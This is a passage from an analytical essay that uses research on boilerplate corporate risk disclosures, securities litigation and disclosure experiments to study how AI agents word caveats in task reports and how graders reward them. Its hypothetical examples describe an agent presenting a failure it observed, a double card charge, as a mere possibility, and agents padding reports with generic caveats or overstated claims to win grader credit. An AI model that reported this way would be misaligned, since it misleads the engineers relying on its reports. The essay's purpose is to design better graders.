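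### The SEC's rule against generic risks

The risk sections of annual reports grew by more than 50% in word count from 2006 to 2014, while the rest of the report grew by about 10%, according to a study that the SEC cites. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that annual reports came to contain more boilerplate and became less specific between 1996 and 2013.

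In August 2020, the SEC (2020) announced that companies would have to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. A company whose risk section runs to more than 15 pages must add a summary of at most two pages. As Cooley PubCo (2023) explains, companies must also group risks under headings and put generic ones at the end, under "General Risk Factors". The rule therefore discourages companies from disclosing generic risks but still allows them to.

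The accounting firm Deloitte and the University of Southern California have tracked the risk sections in filings by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Their first review, of 88 companies, found that these sections were getting longer, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (2023). *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) reports that by 2023, length had stabilized but not fallen at 440 companies.

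These reviews are weak evidence about the rule. They don't compare companies subject to it with companies that weren't, the pandemic gave all companies new risks to report, and a longer section is not necessarily more generic. Covid-19 disclosures provide more direct evidence of boilerplate. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, four law professors, Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard, examined Covid-19 risk factors at 3,000 firms from 2020 to 2023 and found "follow the leader" copying of the first disclosures.

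If agents put general limitations under a separate heading, readers could at least skip them. But agents would still have an incentive to write them if the grader gave credit for any mention under that heading.

### AI as a new risk to mention

Warnings about AI have spread quickly through company filings. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports for AI-related terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024.

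About 26% of all companies mentioned AI in their risk section but not in the description of their business, or roughly six in ten of those that mentioned it as a risk. Some of these warnings are reasonable, since criminals can use AI to attack a company that does not use it. But among 444 risk statements from 50 companies, many were generic or gave no details about how the company was reducing the risk. Mentions rose more than tenfold over four years, so counting them would have made disclosure seem to improve by that much.

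Companies also use AI to write these sections. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study by Redigolo and Marcarini of more than 5 million sentences from risk sections between 2019 and 2024. The number of sentences they classified as AI-generated rose by 38% after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Sections with more of these sentences were shorter and easier to read, but more standardized and less specific to the company. After companies released such sections, trading volumes were lower and prices reacted more weakly and slowly.

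This study comes closest to observing language models writing warnings at scale, but its classifier may be unreliable. A 38% rise implies that the classifier already labeled many sentences as AI-generated before ChatGPT existed. Some of those were probably human-written boilerplate that resembled a model's prose. If so, the classifier partly measures how standardized the text is, and the link between AI use and generic text is weaker than it looks.

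*More Than Human* is more favorable about AI-written corporate disclosure, which it links to larger market responses to earnings releases and smaller errors by analysts. Both results may be right. A manager explaining this quarter's earnings starts from specific figures, and a model can make the explanation clearer. A risk section doesn't start from such figures, so a model with little information about the company can easily fall back on what other companies write. An agent writing a final report is more like the manager because it has a detailed record of its task, unless it has lost that record or gains by ignoring it.

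### "May" when it already has

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a legal reason to list risks. It protects them from some shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements" identifying important factors that could make the actual results differ. Under this protection, known as a safe harbor, a court can dismiss the claim without examining what the company's managers knew or intended. Congress did not define "meaningful", but the report accompanying the law stated that boilerplate would not be enough.

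A warning can also mislead by describing a past event as a possibility. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business. By then, the company already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Shareholders sued after the scandal became widely known in 2018 and the share price fell. A lower court dismissed their claims, but in 2023 a federal appeals court revived some of them. It ruled that the allegation that Facebook had misled investors by presenting the risk as hypothetical was sufficient for the case to continue, but did not find that Facebook had committed fraud. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the company's appeal, then dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the case.

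The payment agent, which had seen the retry charge a card twice in a test, could mislead its user in the same way by writing, "The retry might charge a card twice if the reply times out." This warning would do well on a swap test because it names the right problem and would fit few other tasks. But an engineer who reads "might" will think the agent imagined the problem and may leave it for later.

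Measures based only on the report's text can't catch a known failure described as a possibility, because the same sentence would be honest if the agent had never run the test. A grader with the task record can check whether the failure has already happened. If it has, the report should state it as a fact: "In the test for dropped connections, the retry charged the card twice." The combined reward proposed above should count a "might" about a known failure as a partly missed problem.

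### Why broad warnings survive in court

Broad warnings seem to protect companies in court, despite what Congress intended. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) compared companies' risk sections with judges' decisions on whether the warnings were adequate for the safe harbor. The paper's 2018 version covers 144 lawsuits. Judges were less likely to find a warning inadequate if it was longer and less specific. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in vagueness lowered the probability of an adverse ruling by 13.7%, and the same move in length lowered it by 7.6%.

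The judges' opinions suggest why. When they found a warning inadequate, it was most often because the company had left out an important risk. A broad warning covers more of the ways a forecast can fail than a precise one does, including some that nobody foresaw. Some judges also treated length as a sign of substance, and one approved a warning because it was "virtually identical" to language that an earlier court had accepted.

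The SEC's reviewers showed a similar preference. They were slightly less likely to question a risk section if its phrases were common among companies in the same industry. When they did write to a company, however, their most frequent complaint was lack of specificity. In 200 letters, they asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only 7 times, so a company that learned from these letters would write more warnings.

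These correlations do not prove that vagueness caused the favorable decisions. The vaguer warnings may have been better in ways the study did not measure, and the lawsuit data cover only companies that shareholders chose to sue. Lawyers also still recommend specific warnings. White & Case's *Key considerations for updating 2025 annual report risk factors* advises companies to tailor their risk descriptions to their own circumstances, partly as a defense against fraud claims.

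Still, the findings are a warning to anyone who writes a grading rubric. Congress and the SEC had both said that boilerplate was unacceptable, yet the people applying the standard tended to accept it. A model judge told "do not reward boilerplate" could also accept it if the model detects missing topics more easily than empty statements.

The analogy is limited because an agent does not fear lawsuits. A grader with the task record can also see what went wrong, while a judge at this stage has mainly the two sides' allegations and filings. The company that sells the agent does have a legal interest in broad warnings, but it can satisfy that interest with a permanent notice in the product, such as "AI can make mistakes", without training the agent to repeat it in every report.

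### Readers who are not suspicious enough

The theory of unraveling holds only if readers assume the worst when someone is silent or vague. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In the experiment, a sender saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed high, and the receiver earned more by guessing correctly. Senders mostly revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers guessed too high after silence, and they became suspicious enough only with repeated feedback on the true numbers.

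Deversi and colleagues let senders give vague messages in a similar game. As in their model, senders used ranges that were true but made their numbers look better, and some receivers took the ranges at face value. Receivers learned more overall when the rules allowed only an exact number or silence.

Users of agents rarely get the feedback that helped in the first experiment. An engineer who accepts report A may not hear about a double charge for weeks, and may then blame the card processor. A developer can give graders this feedback by showing them what was wrong with the work after every report. The experiments therefore support training graders to be suspicious more than relying on users to become so.

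### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

A disclosure can even make the rest of a message worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar. They saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. One group of estimators learned that their adviser would profit from a high estimate.

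| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate by about $4 more. The estimators discounted the advice more heavily, by about $6 instead of $3, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors and earned less than those who didn't.

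Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers behave this way because they expect people to discount their advice and exaggerate to offset that, and because they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The second reason depends on human feelings about fairness, so it probably doesn't apply to a trained model. The first could arise from rewards alone. If a grader penalizes overstated claims less when a report ends with a caveat, training will favor overstated claims followed by a caveat. A developer could check this by comparing the number of unsupported claims in reports with and without generic caveats, but no experiment has yet done so for agents.

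The disclosure in the coin experiment also resembled a generic caveat, because estimators learned from it that the advice might be too high but not by how much. An adviser who disclosed the count of each type of coin would have given them information they could use.

Disclosure does not always backfire. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it, so that they could report having none. Similarly, an agent that must report skipped tests may skip fewer of them, as long as it earns a higher reward for sound work than for work with a disclosed defect.

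### Warnings on AI answers

Experiments have compared general disclaimers on AI answers with more specific signs of doubt. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people solve logic problems or estimate quantities in images. Participants first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the model, some saw highlighting where the model was uncertain, and some saw advice that did not state the answer outright.

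These changes reduced overreliance (following the model when it is wrong) but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which also requires following the model when it is right. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly choosing whether to trust the model. Highlighting uncertain text was not enough, perhaps because it marks where a model is uncertain without identifying what could be wrong.

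The wording of doubt also affects how people use an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When the system said "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with its answers less often and gave more accurate answers themselves, mainly because they followed fewer wrong answers. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The first phrase expresses the system's doubt about its own answer, while the second could describe the state of medical knowledge.

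Expressed doubt helps readers most when it varies with the chance of error. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They got better at this when the researchers adjusted the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

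Evidence that readers can check may also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 308 people and found that they relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both gave readers something specific to examine, as would naming a failed test in an agent's report. However, the experiments used short questions and did not test reports on finished work.

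General warnings can still change what people believe. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, showed people true and false news headlines. A general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both the false headlines and the true ones. Labels on particular false headlines reduced belief in those headlines but not in the true ones.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty and an engineer accepts 90% of changes, sound or faulty. A general warning that lowers both rates to 75% has these effects:

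| | No warning | General warning |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes accepted | 18 | 15 |
| Sound changes rejected | 8 | 20 |

The warning prevents three bad acceptances and causes twelve needless rejections, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty change does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. This may well be true for payment code but is probably false for a date format on an internal dashboard. Even for payment code, the warning helps only while the engineer still takes notice of it, and the engineer still accepts 15 of the 20 faulty changes.
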